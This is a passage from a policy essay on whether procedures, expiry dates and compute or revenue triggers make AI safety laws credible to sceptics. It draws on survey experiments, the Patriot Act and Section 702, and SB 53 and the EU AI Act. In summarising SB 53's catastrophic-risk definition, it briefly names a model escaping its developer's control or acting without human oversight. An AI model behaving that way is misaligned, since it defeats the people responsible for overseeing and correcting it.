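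EU law already allowed authorities to withdraw an approved pesticide, and they had recently acted against neonicotinoids, which are dangerous to bees. Zeitlin and his co-authors point out that citizens may not know this. A legislature can therefore include the safeguard people want most and get no credit for it.

These findings apply to some suspicions about AI rules better than others. In the glyphosate dispute, critics feared that regulators were too lenient and relied too much on the manufacturers' evidence, which resembles the worry that an AI safety rule is a weak measure meant to prevent a strong one. But someone who fears censorship or surveillance may see continuous monitoring and a power of withdrawal as the danger itself.

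### Does a good procedure make a bad decision acceptable?

In a second experiment, the same respondents said whether farmers should be free to use glyphosate. Each then saw one of the procedures they had rated most highly and said whether they would accept a decision they disagreed with if officials used that procedure to reach it. That decision was an approval for opponents of glyphosate and a ban for supporters. The main analysis covers 4,331 people and excludes the 42.7% of the sample who had no opinion on glyphosate.

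The odds of accepting the unwelcome decision were 2.1 times as high among respondents who supported the procedure they saw as among those who had merely disliked it less than the rest. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if 30% of the second group accepted, a ratio of 2.1 would mean about 47% in the first. (This simplifies slightly, because the analysis counts "don't know" as a step between "no" and "yes".) Opponents of glyphosate had only about a fifth of its supporters' odds of accepting. An earlier summary, *EU pesticides regulation* (Zeitlin, Weimer and colleagues, 2021), gives a slightly higher odds ratio of 2.33 and reports that a procedure opponents supported cut the probability that they would reject an approval by 40%.

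The researchers measured support for the procedure but did not assign it at random, which is the study's weak point. People who trust officials, or who tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, may both rate procedures highly and accept decisions. The ratio of 2.1 would then partly reflect differences between respondents. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to see either a procedure they like or one they don't.

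Peter Esaiasson and colleagues, political scientists who have run many such experiments, reached a less hopeful conclusion. In a typical design, researchers randomly assign people to be told that elected politicians, experts or a referendum settled an issue, then ask whether they accept the result. People who thought the process was fair were somewhat more willing to accept the decision. But liking the outcome was "still overwhelmingly the strongest determinant of individuals' willingness to accept authoritative decisions", as quoted by Zeitlin's team. The pattern held in national politics and in schools, and in both real settings and invented scenarios.

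Consultation can also make people more willing to accept a procedure without changing their view of the outcome. Beyers and Arras (2020), in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision-making*, gave 2,138 Belgian citizens one of five versions of a newspaper article. Each version reported an invented proposal by the European Environment Agency to ban conventional plastic in food packaging, and the versions differed only in whom the agency had consulted. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of the procedure was 0.35 both without consultation and with a committee of business groups alone. It rose to 0.42 with consumer groups alone, 0.44 with a public consultation and 0.51 with a committee of both business and consumer groups. Acceptance of the ban hardly changed. The 228 company leaders who took part also preferred the mixed committee to no consultation, and their view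 of the ban didn't depend on whom the agency consulted either.

Beyers and Arras found an indirect effect among people hostile to regulation. Citizens on the political right liked the ban less, but were much more willing to accept it if they accepted the procedure. This link was about twice as strong at the far right of the scale as at the far left (0.69 against 0.33). Among company leaders, the link did not vary with political orientation.

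The study gives lawmakers reason to doubt that a better procedure will persuade sceptics to accept a rule. Across all citizens, each extra point of approval for the procedure was associated with about half a point more acceptance of the ban. The mixed committee raised approval of the procedure by 0.17, so acceptance of the ban should have risen by about 0.09 if approval of the procedure caused it. The estimated change was 0.00, with a standard error of 0.02. Much of the association probably arises because people who like a decision think better of how officials reached it.

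However, fair procedure can matter in its own right. Rasmussen and Reher (2022) found that people considered a decision-making process less legitimate when some kinds of interest group had too large a role. A policy that reflected the views of the under-represented groups did not make up for the loss. This fits the Belgian result, which also concerns how people judge the process. It suggests that an AI law drafted mainly with the companies it covers would seem less legitimate to the public, even if its content were popular.

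### Do distrustful people want different things?

Devine, Stoker and Jennings (2023), in *Political Trust and Climate Policy Choice*, tested whether people who distrust the government look for different features in a policy. In October and November 2021, the polling company YouGov showed 1,558 people in Germany four pairs of climate proposals and asked which proposal in each pair they preferred. The proposals varied in seven ways, including taxes, timing, complexity, public support and who recommended them. The researchers compared people who trusted the government in Berlin at least most of the time with people who trusted it only sometimes or almost never.

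Distrustful and trusting people mostly chose alike, although the researchers had expected distrustful people to be more wary of costly and uncertain policies and of proposals from the government. The two groups had identical views on complexity and on proposals from expert panels, and neither responded differently when the government had made the proposal. Distrustful people were less likely to choose proposals that raised the price of goods such as electricity and plastic (43%, against 48% among trusting people). Trusting people were less likely to choose proposals that left higher costs to future generations (45%, against 50% among distrustful people). Preferences were similar even among people who called climate change a hoax.

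This suggests that sceptics want much the same things from a policy as everyone else, which is some good news for lawmakers. But respondents had to choose one proposal from each pair, and as Devine and his co-authors acknowledge, people can agree on how to design a climate policy but disagree on whether to have one. None of the seven features limited what officials could do or let outsiders check on them, so the experiment couldn't test whether safeguards matter more to people who distrust the government. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment on AI, trust also did not predict support for regulation, but more trusting respondents had a stronger preference for government over company authority.

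Earlier studies had linked trust to support for climate policy, and Devine and his co-authors offer two explanations for why their own results differ. People may rely on trust when they know little about a policy, and less so when they can see a table of seven features. Trust in government may also matter more in the United States, where the role of government is a main political dispute. Respondents who thought scientists were spreading panic about climate change out of self-interest did differ from other respondents in their views on taxes. On that issue, suspicion of the experts' motives mattered more than general distrust of the government.

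### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they asked different questions. Procedures strongly affected people's opinions of the procedures themselves, but only sometimes their opinions of the decisions. Whether they affected opinions of the decisions seems to depend on how much people cared about the outcome. In a 2008 experiment that Zeitlin's team summarise, Earle and Siegrist found that fair procedure made people in the United States and Switzerland more willing to accept decisions about medical X-rays, an issue they considered unimportant. It made no difference on issues they considered important, such as genetically modified food in Switzerland.

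Terwel's other experiments fit this explanation. Participants trusted a political board more, and were more willing to accept its advice on carbon storage, when it had heard both environmental groups and industry than when it had heard only one of them, whichever one that was. This held whether the advice was for or against. Few people knew much about carbon storage, so most participants probably had no firm opinion to overcome. Opinions on AI may still be unsettled enough for a rule's design to affect trust and acceptance, but that could change once political parties take sides on a particular rule.

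Zeitlin and his co-authors suggest that their effects were larger because their procedures offered people things they valued, such as independent evidence and a way to undo a mistake, while most earlier studies varied only openness or participation. This is plausible, but their experiment didn't include openness or participation, so it can't compare the two kinds of procedure. The lack of random assignment could also explain the difference. Experiments on expiry dates, audits and published reasons come closer to testing what a wary citizen might look for in an AI rule.

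### What surveys miss about real disputes

Respondents in a survey experiment generally accept the researcher's statement that a procedure has some feature, but in a dispute over a pretext, people disagree about whether the feature is real. When the EU began to reconsider glyphosate, officials reported that they had taken account of 7,000 public studies alongside the manufacturers' evidence. Nominally, this was the feature worth 15 points in the survey. Campaigners attacked the methods of the manufacturers' studies, and the official report didn't explain how the two kinds of evidence were weighed.

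Surveys don't show how opponents react to concessions. During negotiations on a trade agreement between the EU and the United States, the European Commission published more documents and redesigned the part of the deal that protected investors. These major concessions failed to satisfy opponents who had already mobilised. Beyers and Arras invented their packaging ban to keep political debate and media attention from affecting the answers. This made cause and effect easier to identify, but it also removed the pressures that a disputed AI law would face.

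Nearly half of the pesticide sample (48.8%) had never heard of glyphosate, even after five years of controversy. When Zeitlin's team left these people out, support for the procedure had a slightly stronger effect (odds ratio about 2.5). Opponents of glyphosate were also even less willing, relative to its supporters, to accept an unwelcome decision. Familiarity with a dispute apparently doesn't cancel the effect of a good procedure, though having heard of glyphosate is very different from having campaigned against it.

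The samples may also leave out the most distrustful people, because those who think institutions lie to them may be especially unlikely to join a university's survey. Terwel's experiments on motives used students, the Belgian citizens belonged to a self-selected panel, and only 4.4% of the company leaders invited to the Belgian study took part. Participants also answer within minutes and lose nothing by accepting a decision they might fight if it affected their work.

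None of the experiments on procedures named a party or a president as a rule's author. Americans' distrust of the government on AI shifted sharply between the parties when a new president took office. A sponsor's name could therefore easily outweigh a feature worth 15 or 20 points in a survey about pesticides.

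## Do expiry dates reassure people, and do the rules then expire?

None of the procedures in those experiments came with an end date. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless someone renews it, would address the fear that officials will keep a power after the reason for it has gone. American legislators have used such clauses since the 1790s, but an end date can also serve a partisan purpose. Underhill and Ayres mention the Sedition Act of 1798, a law against criticism of the government that was due to expire when John Adams's presidency ended. The date prevented a president of the other party from using the law against Adams's supporters.

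### Who has to act

Under a simple sunset clause, a law ends on a stated date unless the legislature passes a new law to extend it. Its opponents only have to block the renewal, whereas repealing a permanent law takes a majority. In the United States, either chamber of Congress can block a renewal, and so can the president with a veto.

Under a conditional sunset clause, a law ends unless it meets a stated test, such as a finding that it works. Underhill and Ayres distinguish two versions. If renewal is permissive, a good finding allows the legislature to renew the law, but the law still ends if legislators do nothing. If renewal is mandatory, a good finding keeps the law in force unless legislators act to end it. Many laws have only a review date, which requires someone to write a report.

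| Design | If nobody acts | Who must act for the rule to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent law, with or without a review date | It continues | Nobody |
| Simple sunset | It ends | The legislature |
| Conditional sunset, permissive renewal | It ends | An evaluator, then the legislature |
| Conditional sunset, mandatory renewal | It ends | An evaluator |

The more likely a law is to be renewed, the less its expiry date deters rule-makers who have a hidden motive. A law with a 90% chance of surviving each renewal has a 73% chance of surviving three (0.9³), so its sponsors give up little by accepting a five-year limit. With a 30% chance each time, it would have less than a 3% chance of surviving three. To judge how much an expiry date should reassure them, sceptics therefore need to know how often legislatures renew temporary laws and who has the power to renew this one.

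### An asymmetry between liberals and conservatives

Underhill and Ayres tested whether sunset clauses help people accept laws they would otherwise oppose. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 US adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each person one of 18 proposed laws. The laws combined two topics (drug overdoses and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes), three political leanings and three kinds of ending. Among the overdose laws, the liberal one legalised supervised injection sites, the conservative one increased penalties for possession, and the neutral one trained people who respond to overdoses.

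The law had three versions. One had no expiry clause, one expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, and one expired after five years unless the Department of Health and Human Services certified that it had worked. Every version also promised a study of the law's effects, so the certification requirement gave consequences to a study that all the readers expected.

Neither clause raised support overall or changed people's general view of the sponsors' good faith, the law's fairness or the evidence behind it. Both clauses made readers think Congress was less likely to keep a law that had failed, so readers did understand them. The simple clause also made people slightly more confident that the law would work, but the conditional clause did not.

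Liberals supported conservative laws more when the laws had either kind of sunset clause, but neither kind raised conservatives' support for liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker effect" because one side makes a concession that the other doesn't return. They argue that if legislators behave the same way, widespread use of sunset clauses would gradually make the law more conservative.

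The findings on good faith are the most relevant to pretexts, but they are weak. Liberals thought somewhat better of the sponsors of a conservative law when it had a simple sunset, and conservatives thought somewhat better of the sponsors of a liberal law when it had a conditional one. Both differences were only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Conservatives' better opinion of the sponsors also didn't lead them to support the law more. This resembles the Belgian experiment on plastic packaging, where people approved of the procedure but didn't change their minds about the ban.

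Sunset clauses made no detectable difference to respondents with the firmest views. They didn't change how the 212 most liberal Democrats judged conservative laws, or how the 122 most conservative Republicans judged liberal ones. Only a large effect would have been visible in groups this small, but these respondents are probably the most like a committed sceptic.

The study has several limitations. The sample was better educated than the country (77% had a four-year degree) and leaned left, with 857 liberals and 556 conservatives. The study was large enough to test the main effects but not the subgroups, and Underhill and Ayres did not correct for the number of tests they ran. They acknowledge that both policy goals, better health for Medicaid patients and fewer overdose deaths, were fairly liberal. Conservatives might have responded to a sunset on a law whose goal they cared about more.

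Many Republicans want more AI regulation, so AI safety may be a goal of that kind. But if conservatives come to see safety rules as a liberal project, this experiment gives no evidence that an expiry date would win them over.

### Temporary measures as a compromise

Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues (2020) studied a harsher kind of rule in *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures*. In three online experiments between August and November 2016, they asked Jewish Israelis about a proposal to let the Israel Security Agency use physical measures when interrogating Jewish citizens in terrorism cases.

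In the first experiment, 1,206 people judged a measure that would last anywhere from six months to forever. Some read that it was new, and others that it had already been in force for between six months and five years. Among those who judged a new measure, 60.2% approved a temporary version and 55.0% a permanent one. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with only 241 people, the comparison could also have missed a modest effect. In the second experiment, with 402 people, 53.3% approved the measure for six months and 52.6% approved it when the question mentioned no time limit.

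The time limit did matter once people could compare it with something worse. In the second experiment, the researchers offered a six-month version to the 91 people who had rejected the open-ended measure. About 11% accepted, and a similar share of refusers in the first experiment accepted a shorter term. The design can't rule out that some of them gave way because they were asked twice. Sponsors might not expect that some people who had approved the open-ended measure would refuse the temporary one. Only 43.2% of this group approved the six-month version.

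The third experiment gave 395 people a full menu. They could reject the measure, approve it permanently or choose one of three temporary terms.

| Choice | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Reject the measure | 38.7% |
| Approve the shortest term | 27.3% |
| Approve the middle term | 10.4% |
| Approve the longest term | 6.1% |
| Approve it permanently | 17.5% |

More than 60% accepted the measure in some form. The length of the term mattered less than its place on the list: 12.6% chose one year when the shortest option was six months, but 32.5% chose it when it was the shortest option. A legislator could probably make a five-year power look moderate by first proposing ten years.

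People were also more willing to keep a measure than to adopt a new one. In the first experiment, 74.8% approved the measure if it was already in force, compared with 59.2% if it was new. Whether it had existed for six months or five years made no significant difference, and respondents had no information about whether it had worked. Motsenok and colleagues attribute the gap to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer whatever already exists. They accept that some respondents may have taken the proposal to extend the measure as a sign that it had succeeded.

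The two findings support what the legal scholar Emily Berman calls the "sunset paradox", in which some people accept a power they would have refused without a time limit, and people then favor extending it because it already exists. But the evidence is weaker for the first step than for the second, since it depends on a minority who changed their answers and on a set of choices that included a harsher option. All the respondents were laypeople from one country, where governments often pass temporary security measures, and they judged a single policy.

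Motsenok and colleagues suggest requiring a larger majority or a full new legislative process for each extension. Such a requirement would also be a credible signal that legislators intend a power to be temporary, because it would mainly burden those who plan to quietly make it permanent.

### Contact-tracing apps

The COVID-19 pandemic led to a rare set of studies on whether an end date reassures people who fear surveillance. Contact-tracing apps recorded which phones had been near each other so that people could learn if they had been near someone infectious. The apps raised the same worry about misuse of data as mandatory reports on AI training runs.

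In the cleanest test, an expiry date made no significant difference to how likely people were to download an app. Zhang, Kreps and colleagues (2020), in *Americans’ perceptions of privacy and surveillance in the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed about 2,000 US adults in June 2020. Each read a short news article about an invented app with six randomly varied features. The article said the app would expire when the government's disease agency declared the pandemic over, said it would expire when scientists found a successful vaccine, or gave no expiry date. The only feature that made a significant difference was where the data was stored. Keeping it on users' phones instead of a central server raised the likelihood of downloading the app by 5.4 percentage points.

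Many respondents misunderstood the app, even though they could reread the article while they answered. On average they judged 3.2 of five statements about it correctly, and 31% believed it would send them the names of infected people. Some may have overlooked the expiry date. But a technical limit on what officials could collect, described in the same article, had an effect, while the expiry date did not. People may have found it easier to believe a limit that applied from the first day.

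A survey in Taiwan seems to show the opposite, but its design allowed acceptance only to rise. For *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan* (2022), Garrett, Wang and colleagues described one of three tracing systems to each respondent in April 2020, and between 67% and 73% accepted the one they read about. Acceptance rose to between 77% and 82% if the data would be stored for only six months. The researchers put this follow-up question only to people who had said no, so they missed anyone who might have liked the system less with a time limit. They also excluded 2,175 of the 6,000 respondents for failing a comprehension check, but their main model gave nearly identical results with these people included.

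Other safeguards raised acceptance further in Taiwan, to 83% for the government app if the data stayed on people's phones and to 88% for tracking through the telephone network if people could opt out. Both give citizens some immediate control, whereas deletion after six months requires them to trust someone else to delete the data.

In Germany, Kozyreva, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021), in *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies*, also found that people were more willing to accept tracking if the government had to delete the data and stop after six months. Between 55% and 64% accepted the three systems as first described. The most intrusive system was the least popular, but it became nearly as acceptable as the others once respondents considered deletion or an opt-out. A sunset clause may therefore increase support most for the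 least popular measures, which helps a government whether it is sincere or acting on a pretext.

The German study also compared these answers with behaviour. When the government launched a real app, which stored data on users' phones, 36% to 41% of later respondents said they had downloaded it, but only about 30% of the population had. Acceptance in a survey evidently overstates uptake of a real government app.

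Time had a different effect in Germany than in the Israeli experiment. In March 2020, 68% of respondents thought it acceptable for the government to access medical records during the pandemic. By November only 35% did, although infections were rising again. These powers were hypothetical and people had never lived under them, so status quo bias did not apply. The public may judge a proposal more strictly as the shock of an emergency wears off, and an expiry date gives a legislature a reason to revisit the question.

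None of these studies could test whether a government would keep its promise. An end date also doesn't limit how officials use data before that date, which became the issue with Singapore's tracing programme.

### What happened to temporary laws

Sunset clauses seem to help bills pass Congress. Underhill and Ayres cite a study by Frank Fagan and Fırat Bilgel of 1,025 randomly sampled bills from the Congress of 2007 to 2009. About 31% of the bills contained a time limit. Of these, 13% became law, compared with 5% of the permanent bills, or roughly 40 temporary laws and 35 permanent ones. In Fagan and Bilgel's statistical model, which assumes that sunsets make enactment easier, adding a sunset clause to a bill with no other time limit makes it about 60% more likely to pass. The raw gap is larger, perhaps because bills that fund programmes for a few years routinely have time limits, and Congress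 has to pass many of those.

The record at renewal is more mixed. During the 1970s and 1980s about 36 US states adopted sunset reviews, under which a state agency closes unless legislators vote to keep it. A 1990 survey by Richard Kearney, also cited by Underhill and Ayres, found that 12 states had given up on the reviews. They took a lot of time and money, closed fewer agencies than people had hoped, attracted intensive lobbying and drew little public participation. This matters to citizens who fear regulatory capture, because each renewal gives an industry another chance to ask for changes, and the industry is more likely than the public to take part.

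The Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is the standard example of temporary powers that lasted. Congress set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date, which it then extended repeatedly, along with that of a related power from 2004. One of the two, Section 215, let investigators demand business records. Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, before the public knew that the National Security Agency was using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Edward Snowden, an agency contractor, revealed the programme in 2013.

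A renewal vote is a useful check only if legislators know how the law is being used. The sunset on Section 215 did not expose the bulk collection programme, but it gave critics leverage once they had learnt about it. The provision lapsed on 1 June 2015, and a day later Congress restored it in a law that ended the programme. The remaining temporary provisions expired in March 2020, when the two chambers could not agree on another extension. By then, the oldest had lasted more than 18 years.

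The federal ban on assault weapons, by contrast, expired. Congress passed it in September 1994 with a ten-year limit and told the Attorney General to study its effect on violent and drug-related crime. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to another gun bill, but then rejected the whole bill. President George W. Bush had said he would sign an extension, but the ban lapsed that September, and Congress did not restore it over the next two decades. The official evaluation had found that any effect on gun violence was probably small and perhaps impossible to measure reliably, partly because the law had left millions of older weapons and magazines in circulation. The ban lapsed because its supporters failed to get a renewal through both chambers before the deadline, not because of that finding.

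### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act has now followed both patterns. It lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also pick up Americans' messages with those targets, and the FBI can search them without a warrant. Congress passed the provision in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024.

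The 2024 renewal deadline helped critics win some limits on the FBI's searches. An amendment to require warrants failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, but Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches into law. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the FBI's searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The law probably doesn't explain most of the fall, since the FBI had already begun to tighten its procedures.

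The provision lapsed on 12 June 2026, for the first time since 2008, after two short extensions. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Republican leaders in the House failed in April to pass either a five-year extension or the 18-month one that President Trump had demanded. Congress extended the law to 30 April instead. On that day it added six more weeks, with a House vote of 261 to 111, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) attributes the lapse to Trump's decision to make Bill Pulte, a housing official, acting director of national intelligence.

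So the law ended because of an argument over who would run the programme, which had little to do with the law's merits. For citizens who distrust whoever holds office, this is the purpose of an expiry date, because it gave legislators a chance to withdraw a power when they lost confidence in the people who would use it. But anyone who thinks the surveillance prevents attacks has good reason to see the outcome as an argument against putting expiry dates on safety laws.

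The surveillance continued after the lapse. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they expire and that companies must still comply with them. A court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. After that, agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target. Days before the lapse, senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

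Supporters now want to restore the law before the new Congress sits. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to add the extension to the annual defence bill, although the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the supporters include two senior Democrats, Jim Himes in the House and Mark Warner in the Senate. On 12 November the Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other groups objected that adding the extension at this stage, without proper debate and a vote, would be "a serious procedural and substantive failure". Negotiators had not decided whether to include it by 18 November.

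Renewing a power through a defence bill undermines the main benefit of a sunset clause, which is that people who want to keep the power have to defend it in public. A legislator who votes for the bill can say the vote was about soldiers' pay. A sunset clause would reassure sceptics more if the law also required a separate vote on renewal, though a later Congress could override that requirement too.

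### Expiry dates in AI laws

So far, AI laws have used review dates more than sunsets. California's SB 53 has no general expiry date, but it requires a state department to recommend each year, from 2027, whether to update the definitions that determine which models and developers the law covers. The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also has no end date, but it requires the European Commission to review the list of banned uses every year and to report on the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that. A review can improve a rule, but unlike a sunset, it leaves officials' powers in place if they ignore it.

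The EU law does put a time limit on one power, the Commission's ability to change some details of the law, such as the list of high-risk uses. The power lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews for another five unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, objects. Because opponents must act to end the power, the limit offers a sceptic much less reassurance than a sunset clause would.

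Utah put an expiry date in its 2024 AI law, which requires businesses to tell customers in some circumstances that they are dealing with generative AI. The law was due to expire in May 2025, but that spring the legislature moved the date to July 2027 and narrowed the disclosure duty. Supporters of sunset clauses could see this as legislators learning from experience, while someone who suspects that safety laws are decoys could equally see it as a rule getting weaker at its first renewal.

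In September 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to a federal testing programme. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Expiry by default is the form most likely to appeal to people who fear a permanent licensing authority, because the testers would lose their powers if Congress did nothing.

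Other proposals put the time limit on preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on the enforcement of state AI laws. Two senators agreed on a five-year version in June, but their deal collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opponents complained that the ban didn't replace the state rules with federal safety rules, and shortening it didn't address that complaint.

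A federal draft of June 2026 would limit preemption to three years. After the fight over ten years and then five, three may look modest, much as one year looked more attractive to the Israeli respondents when it was the shortest term on the list. But the limit does have substance. When it runs out, states can enforce their own laws again, so companies that prefer a single federal rule would have to ask Congress for more time. Citizens who suspect a decoy are better served when the companies carry that burden. If the federal rule proved weak, its sponsors would have a poor case for extending preemption.

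Three years is also long enough to do harm if the suspicion is correct. States may stop writing laws they can't enforce, and lose the staff and political support to start again. Sponsors could also extend preemption in a bill that Congress has to pass, as supporters of Section 702 hope to do with that provision.

### A rule that lapses as the risk grows

Legislators usually grant surveillance powers in response to a danger that has already appeared, but the worst dangers from AI may lie ahead. A safety law passed in 2027 with a five-year limit would end in 2032, when it might cover much more capable models than its drafters had in mind. Legislators would then have to agree on a renewal in time, and the assault weapons ban and Section 702 show that they can fail to do so even when a law has a great deal of support. Developers could also spend less on compliance as the expiry date approached.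 Underhill and Ayres cite a similar problem with tax credits for renewable energy, whose expiry dates discouraged long-term investment.

A permanent rule can also fail. If it covers the models of 2027 and nobody has to review it, it may be obsolete by 2032 while still appearing to protect people. A deadline forces a decision. This is a fair argument for compulsory review, but it supports expiry only if legislators are more likely to update a law that is about to lapse than to let it lapse, which is uncertain in a divided Congress.

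Evaluation-based renewal is meant to reduce the gamble, since a law that works would continue even if legislators were deadlocked. But a frontier AI law is meant to prevent rare disasters, which makes its success hard to measure. Five years without a disaster could mean that the law worked, that it did nothing, or that the danger never existed. Evaluators of the assault weapons ban struggled to detect its effect even on gun crime, which happens every day.

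A better condition for a citizen who suspects a pretext would be how officials had used the rule. Within a year or two, an evaluator with access to the files can check whether an agency kept safety reports away from the police and tax authorities, whether it investigated large companies as readily as small ones, and whether it ever acted on what it learned. These checks also bear more directly on the rule's purpose than a count of disasters does. They wouldn't show that the law made anyone safer, so legislators would still need to judge that separately.

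The choice of evaluator then becomes a source of suspicion. In the American experiment, a federal department certified whether the law had worked, and the conditional clause did no better than the simple one. Respondents may have seen little difference between trusting Congress and trusting a department. With mandatory renewal, the evaluator can also keep a law in force, which makes it a target for capture.

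Legislators can also limit the damage from a lapse by deciding which powers remain afterward. If Section 702 is not revived, the government relies on individual court orders, so surveillance becomes slower and narrower but does not end. An AI law could work the same way. The duties to publish safety plans and report incidents could be permanent, while the powers that worry people most, such as inspecting a company's systems or demanding lists of its customers, would expire unless Congress renewed them. Congress did something similar in 2006, when it kept expiry dates on two disputed parts of the Patriot Act and made 14 others permanent. It voted on those two repeatedly over the next 14 years and rewrote one of them.

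Such a split would suit people who fear surveillance better than people who fear a decoy. For the second group, inspection may be the only part of the law with any force, and the clause would end it first. The supermajority that Motsenok and colleagues suggest would have the same drawback, because it would make a power that was preventing accidents as hard to renew as one that officials had abused.

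## Does a narrow technical trigger keep a rule to its stated purpose?

A trigger is the condition that decides which developers or models a rule covers, so it limits whom officials can use the rule against. Officials will find it hard to turn a safety rule against a start-up, a hobbyist or a political website that it doesn't cover. A government that wanted to punish a hostile news site for running a chatbot might manage it under a law on "AI systems", but not under a law on companies that spend $100 million training a single model. A narrow trigger removes most of the targets that an insincere legislator would want, and a sincere one gives up little by accepting it if the danger really does come from the largest models.

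A narrow trigger does not stop officials from using a rule for other purposes against the companies it covers. A few of those companies answer questions for a large share of the public, so an official who wanted to shape what chatbots say about politics would need power over only those few. The order that stopped Anthropic from distributing its most advanced models in June 2026 applied to a single company. People who fear censorship therefore need limits on what officials may demand, as well as on which companies the rule covers.

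Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor Zeitlin's team varied who a rule would cover, so their studies don't show whether narrow triggers reassure sceptics. The case for such triggers rests on rule-makers' incentives.

### What current laws count

| Trigger | Figure in current law | Who could manipulate it | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations (California's SB 53) or 10^25 (EU AI Act) | Developers, through what they count as training | Rarely, because most companies keep the figure secret |
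| Company revenue | More than $500 million a year (SB 53, New York's RAISE Act) | Companies, by splitting up or delaying sales | Yes if the company is listed, otherwise with difficulty |
| Tested capability | No set figure; SB 53 lets large developers define their own | Whoever designs or runs the test | Only if someone publishes the test and the results |
| Size of harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (SB 53) | Whoever predicts the harm | After an accident, but hardly before |

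The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, meaning single calculations such as multiplications. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, would need about 8,000 years to do that many at 40% of its top speed, so no hobbyist will cross this threshold by accident. Every developer above it must publish basic facts about new models and report serious incidents. The heavier duties, such as publishing and following a safety framework, apply only if the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

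Developers have some freedom in how they count the computing used to train a model. SB 53 includes the computing used to adjust a model after its first training run, but other questions remain open. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask whether a developer should also count the computing that generated artificial training data, or count a run twice if it crashed and restarted from a saved copy. A company near the threshold can choose the counting rules that keep it below. Regulators who suspect this will want to inspect its training records, so a trigger that looks narrow can lead to the intrusive inquiries that people who fear surveillance expect.

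Citizens can't check how much computing was used to train a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish details about a new model, including the languages it supports, but not its training compute, so outside analysts can only estimate it. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded 10^26 operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Both could be right, because the law also covers developers that have started a training run and intend to use that much computing, though outsiders can't see those intentions either.

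Revenue is easier to verify, and SB 53 counts affiliates together, which makes it harder for a company to escape the heavier duties by splitting up. But a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet on sale has little revenue, so it could train a very capable model and owe only the lighter duties.

SB 53 uses the size of harm to define what its duties cover rather than who has them. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A false claim about an election fits none of these, so the definition is a better answer to fears of censorship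 than any compute figure. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, which will bother people who see the government as the main danger.

A harm trigger depends on a prediction, and an official who wants to stop a model can forecast a large accident while its developer forecasts none. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the federal bill that Anthropic drafted would let the government block models only if they threatened harm on the same scale as in SB 53. The Next Web reported that officials would have to prove the danger to a court. This would help, because the people making the forecast wouldn't also judge it.

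### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C₀ operations to produce today will take

C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

operations after t years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about 6. What needs 10^26 operations today would then need 10^26 ÷ 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, in two years. That is below even the EU's line. The EU set its figure ten times lower than California's, but at this pace a tenfold margin lasts only about 15 months.

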